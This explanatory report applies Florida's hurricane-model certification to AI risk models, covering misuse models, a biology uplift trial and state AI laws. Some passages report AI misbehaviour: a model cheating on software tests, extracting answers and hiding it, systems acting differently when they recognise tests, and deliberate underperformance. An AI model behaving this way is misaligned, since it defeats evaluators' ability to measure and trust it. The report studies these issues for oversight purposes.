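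Some links between tasks and factors are weak. The model ties Cybench to a victim's willingness to pay, because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography and better encryption might help criminals bargain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this factor and the size of ransoms may have little to do with either.

Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, because covering all nine would have required thousands of estimates. For the rest, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, for which it published the results below.

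| AI available to criminals | Most likely yearly harm | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million–1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million–2.9 billion |

The first figure almost matches the baseline of $102 million, but the two can't be compared directly. The baseline multiplies best guesses together, whereas the new figures come from 100,000 random draws from the estimators' ranges. When the modellers compared averages instead, AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. Because AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, the second row may be the better guide to late 2026.

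Human experts expected AI to add much more harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because five versions of one language model have the same training and may share the same mistakes. Language models' estimates also varied less than AI researchers' estimates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while those of 1,321 researchers ran from 0% to 70%.

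The simulated experts sometimes estimated that AI would help criminals less if it could solve a harder task, although they had been told it could solve the easier ones too. In the espionage scenario and one involving ransomware at large companies, they estimated that the AI of 2025 would reduce the harm. The reason they gave was that the tools might mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average, so part of the estimated reduction comes from the method.

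Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and think the model is more useful for comparing risks and finding disagreements. In the LessWrong discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modellers said that simply asking experts for the total would lose the information about where the risk comes from, and that an explicit structure makes disagreements clear. The number of groups is a good example. Because the working is public, anyone can replace the 40% and see the effect, which is more than outsiders can do with most commercial hurricane models.

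### Set beside a catastrophe model

| Part of a catastrophe model | Counterpart in the ransomware model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of storms, each with a yearly rate | 2,000 attempts a year | One type of attack, with no range of sizes |
| Location, construction and value of each building | A typical firm with 75–250 employees | No list of actual firms or their defences |
| Wind speed | The hardest benchmark task an AI system can solve | Wind causes the damage, while a score is only evidence of ability |
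| Vulnerability function | Chance of success at each step, for each level of AI | Mostly expert opinion instead of insurance claims |
| Loss after deductibles and limits | Ransom plus recovery cost | Survey averages, with no policy terms |
| Average yearly loss | Expected yearly harm | Close match |
| Probable maximum loss | None | |

The closest match is between the vulnerability function and the chances of success, since both turn the strength of a hazard into expected damage. A hurricane modeller can compare a vulnerability function with thousands of claims after each storm, but no one has a record of attacks by criminals whose AI could solve exactly a given benchmark task. An earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), gives this lack of precedents as the reason for relying on experts, and notes that the US Nuclear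 Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants.

The loss data are also poorer for AI risk. Insurers know what they paid after a hurricane, but plausible estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime differed by several orders of magnitude, according to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which narrowed the range.

The lack of a probable maximum loss matters most for catastrophes. The range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion reflects differing opinions about the average annual loss. According to the team's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the distributions represent the experts' uncertainty. They don't show how losses vary from year to year, so a capital supervisor couldn't read the top of the range as a 1-in-20-year loss.

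An average also doesn't show whether the harm comes all at once. The baseline has about 128 successful attacks a year at roughly $0.8 million each, for a total of $102 million. One $1.02 billion attack every ten years would have the same average but would threaten an insurer or a government much more. Murray and colleagues recognise that the damage per attack probably includes rare, very large losses. They suggest modelling these separately in future, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

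Some of the team's other scenarios come closer to a catastrophe. In one, a state's hackers open the circuit breakers at about 30 electrical substations, and around a million customers lose power. But the model can't easily handle attacks that nobody has tried, because the baseline number of attackers is then zero, and multiplying it to reflect AI's effect still gives zero. The model also leaves out improvements in defence and safeguards that might keep criminals from using an AI system. A hurricane model doesn't need to include safeguards of that kind, and the only improvement in defence it needs to include is better building.

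*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a counterpart for biological attacks. It divides an attack by a novice into research, procurement, building and deployment, and produces a score meant to resemble the expected casualties per incident. This score is also an average, and gathering evidence about the building stage requires a laboratory.

### Do good test scores mean success in the laboratory?

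Language models have outperformed experts on written biology tests, including tests of planning and correcting laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether this ability helps beginners working with real equipment. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

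The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus), which together model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

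| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further through the tasks, with higher completion at 21 of 22 steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate disadvantage and a substantial benefit.

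The participants' experience suggests why high scores did not lead to more success. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

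Whether the trial is reassuring depends on the threshold. If a developer had promised to act when AI tripled a beginner's chance of success at a typical task, the result would suggest that mid-2025 models had not reached that point. If the threshold were a 50% increase, the trial could not show whether they had reached it. So few people in either group finished the core sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it.

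The trial also provides a rare check on expert estimates, the main input to AI risk models. In a separate survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both the beginners' success and the contribution of AI. This is only one case, and beginners were much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected. Still, a modeller who relied on expert opinion alone could have started with the wrong numbers.

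The trial doesn't show what AI could do for an actual attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of a complete project. They could use AI only during their sessions, after four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the models. People with more experience of AI might have benefited more. But the researchers used models without the safety filters that normally block some answers, so an ordinary user might have received less help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

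A certifier would also want to know who paid for the trial. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board and gave advice on parts of the design, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before the participants began work, which made it harder to switch to a more convenient one later.

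The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models. Participants did most of the work with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got access to GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results came out in February 2026, and there seems to be no published trial of the same kind with that year's models. Developers can rerun a written test within days of finishing a new model, but this trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish.

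## Which of the hurricane tests could be applied to AI?

Most of the Florida Commission's tests could be adapted to AI. A certifier could adopt disclosure in a fixed format, supervised runs, sensitivity analysis and logic checks with fairly modest changes. Comparison with past events would be a much weaker test, because few suitable events exist. An acceptance that lasts more than two years would be of little use for AI systems that developers replace within weeks.

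There seems to be no published comparison between the Florida Commission's reviews and AI testing, so nobody has yet had a chance to criticise the one below. But several groups have made broader proposals to use insurers' methods for AI.

### Proposals to borrow from insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) asks firms such as Moody's and Verisk to build catastrophe scenarios for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. Each scenario would define an event, estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss, and trace how the loss spreads between companies. The London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already produced similar scenarios for cyberattacks. The paper also suggests using an AI system's test scores to help set its premium, in place of claims records.

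The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. The co-authors include people from Moody's, the insurance broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, although not all of them endorse every claim.

Nuclear power is the precedent most relevant to Florida's approach. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were rating nuclear incidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data, partly because they invested in on-site inspections and their own engineers. This is encouraging for an AI certifier because the Florida Commission also depends on experts who visit and examine the model. But a nuclear reactor stays much the same for decades, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

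Trout and colleagues agree that this objection has merit, and they expect actuarial models of AI to keep lagging behind the technology. They compare the problem to climate change, which also alters the odds insurers rely on, but over decades instead of months.

Murray and colleagues, who built the ransomware model, use nuclear power and aviation as examples because both industries moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, cites research on extreme insurance losses and terrorism insurance.

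### Disclosure in a fixed format

The Florida Commission prescribes in detail how modelling organisations present their submissions. An organisation must quote each standard and answer every part of it separately, and may not simply restate the standard as its answer. The rules also cover charts. For example, a map of changes must use a colour scale centred on zero, with grey in the middle. Anyone can therefore compare two submissions item by item.

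An AI developer could report its tests in the same way. On the form, the developer would state the exact version of the system, the tools and time the system had, the number of attempts at each task, whether safety filters were on, and how the testers scored the results. The form for an AI risk model would list the best estimate, range and source of each number.

One objection is that the form would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues write that a standard with specific requirements needs revision as fast as the technology changes, while one that only requires "best practices" gives auditors little guidance. They prefer standards based on measured performance. A car inspector learns more by measuring the braking distance than by checking that the car has brakes. Similarly, an AI auditor learns more by counting how many attacks get past the safeguards than by checking that safeguards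 exist.

A certifier could deal with this by separating the list of tests from the questions about how the developer ran them. The questions would still make sense in several years, so they could stay fixed, while the certifier could update the list every few months. Florida's two-year cycle would be too slow for the list but would probably suit the rest of the form.

Some AI results are also dangerous to publish, such as the exact steps that helped a beginner make a toxin. Florida uses closed sessions to protect companies' trade secrets, and the same arrangement would work for public safety. The developer would publish the scores and show the details only to reviewers.

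### Tests under the examiner's control

Florida's examiners watch the model run because a company could otherwise adjust it to produce the right answers. The Professional Team reviewed Verisk's model for four days in March 2025 and another day on April 3, according to the Florida Commission's report.

For AI, an independent tester would choose the tasks and run them on the version that customers will use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, already tests some models before release, but on less independent terms than Florida's. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. In Florida, a modelling organisation can remove trade secrets from the Professional Team's public report, but the commissioners can still read any passage whose removal the team disputes. A certifier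 could apply the same rule to AI, letting a developer edit the public version but not the regulator's copy.

A harder problem is that an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. A programmer could make hurricane software do this too, but reviewers could look for the instruction in the code. Nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour by reading its code. Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, but not as well as people.

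A system that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the effect on the results could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system takes a dangerous action in 10% of real cases, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers would then see the dangerous action in only 2% of tests. They could correct for this if they knew the recognition rate, but a small error in that rate could cause a large error in their estimate. If they thought the system recognised 90% of tests, they would estimate that it takes the dangerous action in 20% of real cases, twice the true rate.

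Testers can reduce the problem by making tasks more like ordinary work, reading the system's written reasoning, and checking whether its behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test. A supervised run should include these steps, but its result would still be less dependable than Florida's, where the main purpose of the run is to confirm that the software produces the numbers in the filing.

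### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even a well-supervised test can fail to produce a usable number. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 by estimating its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time, not how long the system can run.

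GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it exploited faults in the test setup, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR therefore had to decide how to count the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
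| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. R&D World reported that METR had good access, including to the model's unedited reasoning before release, but METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A certifier might hope for the precision that Florida requires of hurricane models. When an organisation runs the same model on two software platforms, the loss costs must agree to the third decimal place and the probable maximum losses must be within 0.5% of each other.

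A certifier can't remove the ambiguity in scoring, but it could choose the main scoring rule before the test and also require results under the alternatives. The right rule depends on the question. Cheating is a failure if an employer wants to know whether an AI system can do a job properly, but if a regulator wants to know whether the system could help to break into a computer network, its ability to find and exploit a bug is relevant evidence.

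### Varying every input of a misuse model

Sensitivity analysis is probably the easiest test to apply to AI, because it needs no record of past disasters. As in Florida's Form S-6, the analyst varies all the inputs at once and works out which cause most of the spread in the result.

The following model of ransomware attacks multiplies five inputs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Input | Middle value | 5–95% range | Share of the spread |
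|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 10–40 | 6.7% |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 50–200 | 6.7% |
| Chance of success without AI | 4% | 2–8% | 6.7% |
| Multiplier on that chance due to AI | 2 | 1–4 | 6.7% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $0.1–10 million | 73.4% |

The middle values give 160 successful attacks a year and a loss of $160 million. To find the spread, assume that the inputs are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms of the inputs then add up, so the analyst can calculate each share directly instead of running the model 100 times:

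Share of input i = (log rᵢ)² / sum over all inputs j of (log rⱼ)²

Here r is the top of an input's range divided by the bottom, which is 4 for each of the first four inputs and 100 for the loss per success. The square of log₁₀ r is 0.36 for each of the first four and 4 for the loss per success, for a total of 5.45. The loss per success accounts for 4 / 5.45, or 73.4%, of that total.

The 5–95% range for the total is about $11 million to $2.4 billion. If testers knew the effect of AI exactly, the range would narrow only slightly, to $12 million–$2.1 billion. If insurers knew the loss per success exactly instead, it would narrow to $40–640 million. A certifier who wants a better estimate of the total should therefore ask for better claims data before another test of the AI system.

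But a certifier may be more interested in how much harm the AI system adds. Only the multiplier affects the ratio between the loss with AI and the loss without it, because the other four inputs cancel out, even though the multiplier ties with three of them for the least effect on the total loss. The loss with AI could range from unchanged to four times as high, and only better evidence about AI would narrow that range.

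The result also depends on whether the analyst measures the spread in the logarithm of the loss, as in the table, or in dollars, as Florida does. In dollars, learning the loss per success would remove about 45% of the variance, and learning any other single input would remove only 1.4%. The remaining 49% or so comes from combinations of inputs, such as a year with both many successful attacks and large losses from each.

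### Whose ranges?

Critics could object that the ranking only reflects the opinions of whoever chose the ranges. In the example, if the loss per success had a fourfold range like the other inputs, each of the five inputs would account for 20% of the spread.

Murray and colleagues measured how much knowing one of the four main factors in their models (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) changes the distribution of total harm. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in any of their nine scenarios, and all four contributed to a similar degree.

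They also asked which factors accounted for the change in harm when criminals gained access to AI. The answer varied by scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The simulated experts' reasons included a higher risk of police detection and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

Florida specifies the ranges for most of the inputs in Form S-6, so every organisation runs the same exercise. An AI certifier could also publish standard ranges, and let developers submit a second analysis with their own. The standard ranges would still be uncertain, but a developer couldn't make an awkward input look unimportant by giving it a narrow range.

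### Attackers adapt

The example also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is less plausible for crime than for hurricanes because criminals choose their targets. If AI makes break-ins easier, they may move on to richer victims, and the loss per success would then rise with the AI multiplier. A correlation of 0.5 between the two on the logarithmic scale would raise the top of the range from $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion, without changing the range of any single input.

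Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which was known for both encrypting and stealing victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A model that includes the chance of encrypting a victim's systems would contain a step the criminals no longer need. Murray and colleagues expect to have to update their models constantly and replace some of them.

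Cybercrime data go out of date quickly for the same reason, and sources more than a year old may not reflect current crime. By contrast, the Florida Commission allows hurricane modellers to use land-cover data from 2021 in submissions due in November 2026, because forests and suburbs change slowly.

Defenders and developers adapt too. According to Trout and colleagues, developers have quickly patched flaws that researchers found in leading AI models. A risk estimate could therefore be too high if it counts flaws that have since been patched, or too low if it assumes criminals still behave as they used to.

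A certifier could require modellers to include at least one scenario in which attackers adapt to a new defence, and to show how much this changes the result. It could also set a maximum age for data. These measures would make a model's assumptions about adaptation clear, but reviewers would have little evidence to judge whether they were right.

### Logical relationships

Florida checks that a model's losses move in the right direction, for example that a stronger house doesn't cost more to insure than a weaker one. With everything else equal, an AI risk model should satisfy similar rules:

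- Expected harm does not fall when the AI system can do an additional dangerous task.
- Expected harm does not rise when the developer adds a safeguard or the victims fix a software flaw.
- A more skilled group succeeds at least as often as a less skilled one against the same target.

Reviewers could also check that an AI system doesn't do worse on a test when it has more time or a useful hint. If it does worse, the test may be faulty, or the system may be underperforming on purpose.

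The first of these rules would have flagged cases where SaferAI's simulated experts expected a more capable AI system to help criminals less. A check on total harm alone would have missed some of these reversals. In the scenarios on data breaches, sales of network access, and attacks that overload a victim's systems, Murray and colleagues found that at least one factor fell when criminals had the AI of 2025, even though total harm rose. The reviewer therefore has to check each factor, and probably each step of the attack.

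However, a reversal can be correct. A more capable AI system might be better at refusing criminals' requests, or might help defenders more than attackers. An unreliable tool could also slow down a skilled hacker. Florida asks the organisation to justify exceptions. The same approach would work here, and a modeller who believed that AI slowed down skilled hackers would have to provide evidence.

As in Florida, these checks test only the direction of a change, not its size.

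### Could the incidents of 2026 serve as historical storms?

The closest AI equivalent of Florida's test on known hurricanes would be to run an AI risk model on a past incident. Reviewers would enter what was known beforehand, such as the AI system's test scores, the type of attacker and the victim's defences, and compare the model's prediction with what happened. Companies disclosed several security incidents involving AI agents in 2026, so reviewers could make the first such comparisons.

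Some of those incidents happened inside tests, as did the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Such incidents are useful evidence of what an AI system can do, and a reviewer could use one to check one or two steps in an attack model. But no criminal chose a target, no victim decided whether to pay, and the defences were those of a test environment. In this respect they resemble the wind-tunnel tests of whole houses that insurers in the United States fund, which help to show how much damage a given wind does but not how often that wind will blow.

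There are also few incidents. If there were three comparable incidents in a year, the true average could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 8.8 a year, a fourteenfold range. The relative uncertainty is the same for Florida's category 5 hurricanes, because it depends only on the number of events.

Hurricane losses depend on how many buildings are in the storm's path, and AI losses similarly depend on how much AI is used. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If that happened again and the rate of incidents per dollar stayed the same, three incidents in one year would become at least twelve the next. If there were still only three, the rate would have fallen by at least three-quarters. Without good data on use, a reviewer can't tell whether AI systems are becoming safer.

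Many AI incidents also never reach the public record. A hurricane is obvious when it arrives, but an AI agent that fails may keep producing plausible, wrong answers without anyone noticing. Trout and colleagues add that many legal cases are settled privately and that developers are unlikely to voluntarily report near misses that could harm their reputations. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information.

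Finally, the record has few severe events, so a model could match every incident to date and still be badly wrong about a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues say that security researchers uncovered most of the documented vulnerabilities in AI applications and tools before anyone exploited them at scale. They found no major loss from attacks that could affect AI agents of every kind at once, which researchers have so far only demonstrated.

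Ordinary AI incidents should accumulate faster than category 5 landfalls, which would give a certifier more data for testing risk models. The certifier would need to keep a dated copy of each risk model and test it on later incidents, so that the modeller couldn't fit it to the results. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database that would record, among other things, the AI model involved, the estimated loss, the causes, and whether the incident happened before or after release. Reviewers could use the release information to separate incidents in testing from those in real use.

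Even then, incidents would mostly provide evidence about the AI systems and criminals of the recent past. A hurricane modeller can still learn something from a storm in 1935, but an attack that used last year's AI may be little help in predicting attacks that use next year's AI.

### Change control

The Florida Commission wants insurers to use exactly the model it reviewed, so it suspends a model if a correction changes a loss cost by more than 1% in any ZIP code. The equivalent for AI would be to compare each new version with the version testers examined, and repeat the full review if the results differed too much.

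An AI certifier couldn't use a 1% limit, because an AI system can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If a system succeeds about half the time, testers would need roughly 20,000 independent runs of each version to detect a difference of one percentage point with reasonable confidence. With 100 runs per version, they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. A certifier would have to set wider limits and give more weight to what the developer changed.

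METR has already used an approach like this. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement on models similar to GPT-5, which it had evaluated earlier. It found no important changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what the model had the means to do. METR limited this judgement to the dangers of automated AI research and of AI systems that copy themselves and operate without permission.

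This approach can miss the combined effect of small updates. Five updates that each raise a dangerous capability by 20% would bring it to about 2.5 times its original level, although each one might look minor. A certifier should therefore compare every update with the last version that had a full review, rather than with the previous update.

Two of the Florida Commission's rules on errors would need little change to apply to AI. An organisation that finds a difference between the accepted model and the one its clients use must explain how it found the difference, what caused it and how it will prevent others like it. If a review reveals an error in a hurricane model that probably also exists in the company's flood model, the company must report it for both. AI developers often build several products on the same model, so a flaw in one may well be present in the others.

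### Expiry

The strongest objection to copying Florida's whole process is that it is too slow for AI. A Florida review takes six to eight months, and an acceptance under the 2025 standards will last about 28 months if the commissioners vote in mid-2027. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete continued to double every four months, it would grow about threefold to fourfold during the review and 128-fold while the acceptance was in force. The danger might not grow at the same rate, but a certificate that old would provide little information about the AI systems then in use.

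Trout and colleagues point out that a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses when developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. But the new version may contain new flaws, and people have had little time to find them.

One way to handle the difference in speed is to certify the AI risk model separately from the AI system. Murray and colleagues designed their models to allow this. Their experts estimated in advance how much harm would follow if AI could do each of several benchmark tasks, so assessing a new AI system requires only new test results. The certifier could review the risk model once a year, and testers could run the benchmarks on each new AI system in days.

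This works only while the benchmarks can still distinguish between systems. Once an AI system can do every task, the risk model produces the same estimate for it and for every more capable successor. The human experts' estimates also became more spread out, with more extreme values, for AI that could do every task, a kind of system nobody had yet observed. A certifier could therefore make the acceptance expire when a new system solves most of the benchmark tasks, even a month after the review.

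## Who could certify AI risk models, and what do current laws provide?

No regulator yet certifies AI risk models. Several US states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The European Union expects developers to model the risks of their systems but lets them choose the method. Under these rules, reviewers mostly look at how a developer manages risk, whereas Florida's reviewers of catastrophe models examine the numbers a model produces and the software behind them.

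### The Florida Commission's advantages

The Florida Commission gets its authority from a rule in the *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025) that home insurers may use only accepted models in their rate filings. A modelling organisation whose model is not accepted loses those insurers' business.

Developers don't need an AI risk model to release an AI system, and other companies don't need one to buy or insure the system. A certifier could therefore approve or reject a model without affecting anyone's decisions.

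Illinois comes closest to a condition of use. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and a developer is large if its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. To meet the condition, a developer only has to file a form listing its names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay its share of the state's costs. The legislature could later add a stricter requirement to the same condition, such as an accepted risk model.

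The Florida Commission also has a narrow question to answer, because it only judges estimates of losses on insured homes in one state. The AI laws cover much more. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

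- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California uses the same measure but that New York's threshold is 100 people. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, however, New York's amended law has the same definition as California's.

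A legislature could ask for a risk model that estimates the yearly probability of an incident meeting this definition, but these states have not done so. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model would not provide this estimate. The average successful attack in that model costs about $0.8 million, far less than $1 billion. Human criminals also direct the attacks, so they probably wouldn't count as attacks without meaningful human oversight.

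Florida's Catastrophe Fund provides secure funding for the Florida Commission's staff and expenses. State law also protects commissioners from lawsuits over their official actions, so they can vote against a large company's model without fear of being sued personally.

New York is only starting to build similar expertise. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks (Infobae, 2026, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*). The centre could become something like Florida's Professional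 Team.

AI laws already protect developers' secrets well. Under the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors see unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. The public can't get the unredacted audit reports through freedom-of-information requests. Florida's panel worked for ten years before the legislature gave catastrophe modellers a comparable exemption.

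Illinois may protect secrets too strongly, because the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer has to describe and justify what it removed, but officials may never read the removed text. Florida's commissioners can read deleted text if the Professional Team disputes the deletion.

A certifier of AI risk models would probably have about as many applicants as the Florida Commission, which accepted models from six organisations in its latest round. Few companies have enough computing power and revenue to be large frontier developers. But an AI developer may release several systems a year, while a hurricane modeller normally submits one model every two years.

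### What each law provides

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Outside check | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published in 2025; supports duties in force since August 2025 | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The AI system |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | – |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; state to set up the scheme by 2028 | Voluntary | The verifier's qualifications and methods |
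| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | Registration of auditors | The auditor's conduct and independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit | Compliance and internal controls |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed March 2026; in force from January 2027 | None required | – |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York requires the same frameworks and reports, but its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. It also requires developers to summarize, every three months, the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

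New York's law originally went further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly independent audit in the version signed in December 2025, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law no longer requires one. The final act does let the new office make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York might still ask for more detail about how developers estimate risk.

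The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. By contrast, a hurricane modeller that fails Florida's review loses access to the state's whole market.

### How far does the Illinois audit reach?

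Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Each auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier AI safety. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

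A developer's framework might promise extra safeguards once a system solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor can check that staff ran the tasks, recorded the score and added the safeguards on time. The audit does not clearly cover whether 70% is the right threshold, or how likely a serious attack is when a system scores below it, so a developer could pass with a badly chosen threshold.

Some auditors may go further. Cooley expects that they will have to evaluate judgements about catastrophic risk and verify that safeguards work. The bill's section on federal equivalents also supports a broader reading, because it requires any federal substitute to include independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". The first reports, due from 2028, should show how auditors interpret the duty.

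Developers may prefer a narrow audit. Cooley warns that an audit report can guide regulators to a company's weaknesses and become evidence in a lawsuit. Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A precise probability is easier to challenge than a general description, which may discourage developers from publishing the numbers a certifier would need.

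### California's private verifiers

SB 813 is the only one of the state laws that would have officials examine a method of assessing AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

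Officials examine the verifier's method. A verifier could still use that method to judge a developer's risk model, but the law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and the state doesn't endorse the AI systems that verifiers assess. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. The law may give developers a modest incentive to take part, because courts can treat an audit that follows a standard identified under the law as relevant, though not conclusive, when someone claims that an AI system caused harm.

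California's AB 1405 applies to people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), its main rule bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting such audits from January 1, 2029. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct. Registration doesn't show that an auditor can tell a good risk model from a bad one. The requirement also starts a year after the first Illinois audits, so developers will have to choose auditors before California has a public register of them.

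### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. They can express the estimate as a number, a score or a position on a risk matrix.

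The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators test the AI system but need not check the probability estimates based on the results. Developers send their risk analysis to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission and can question the analysis.

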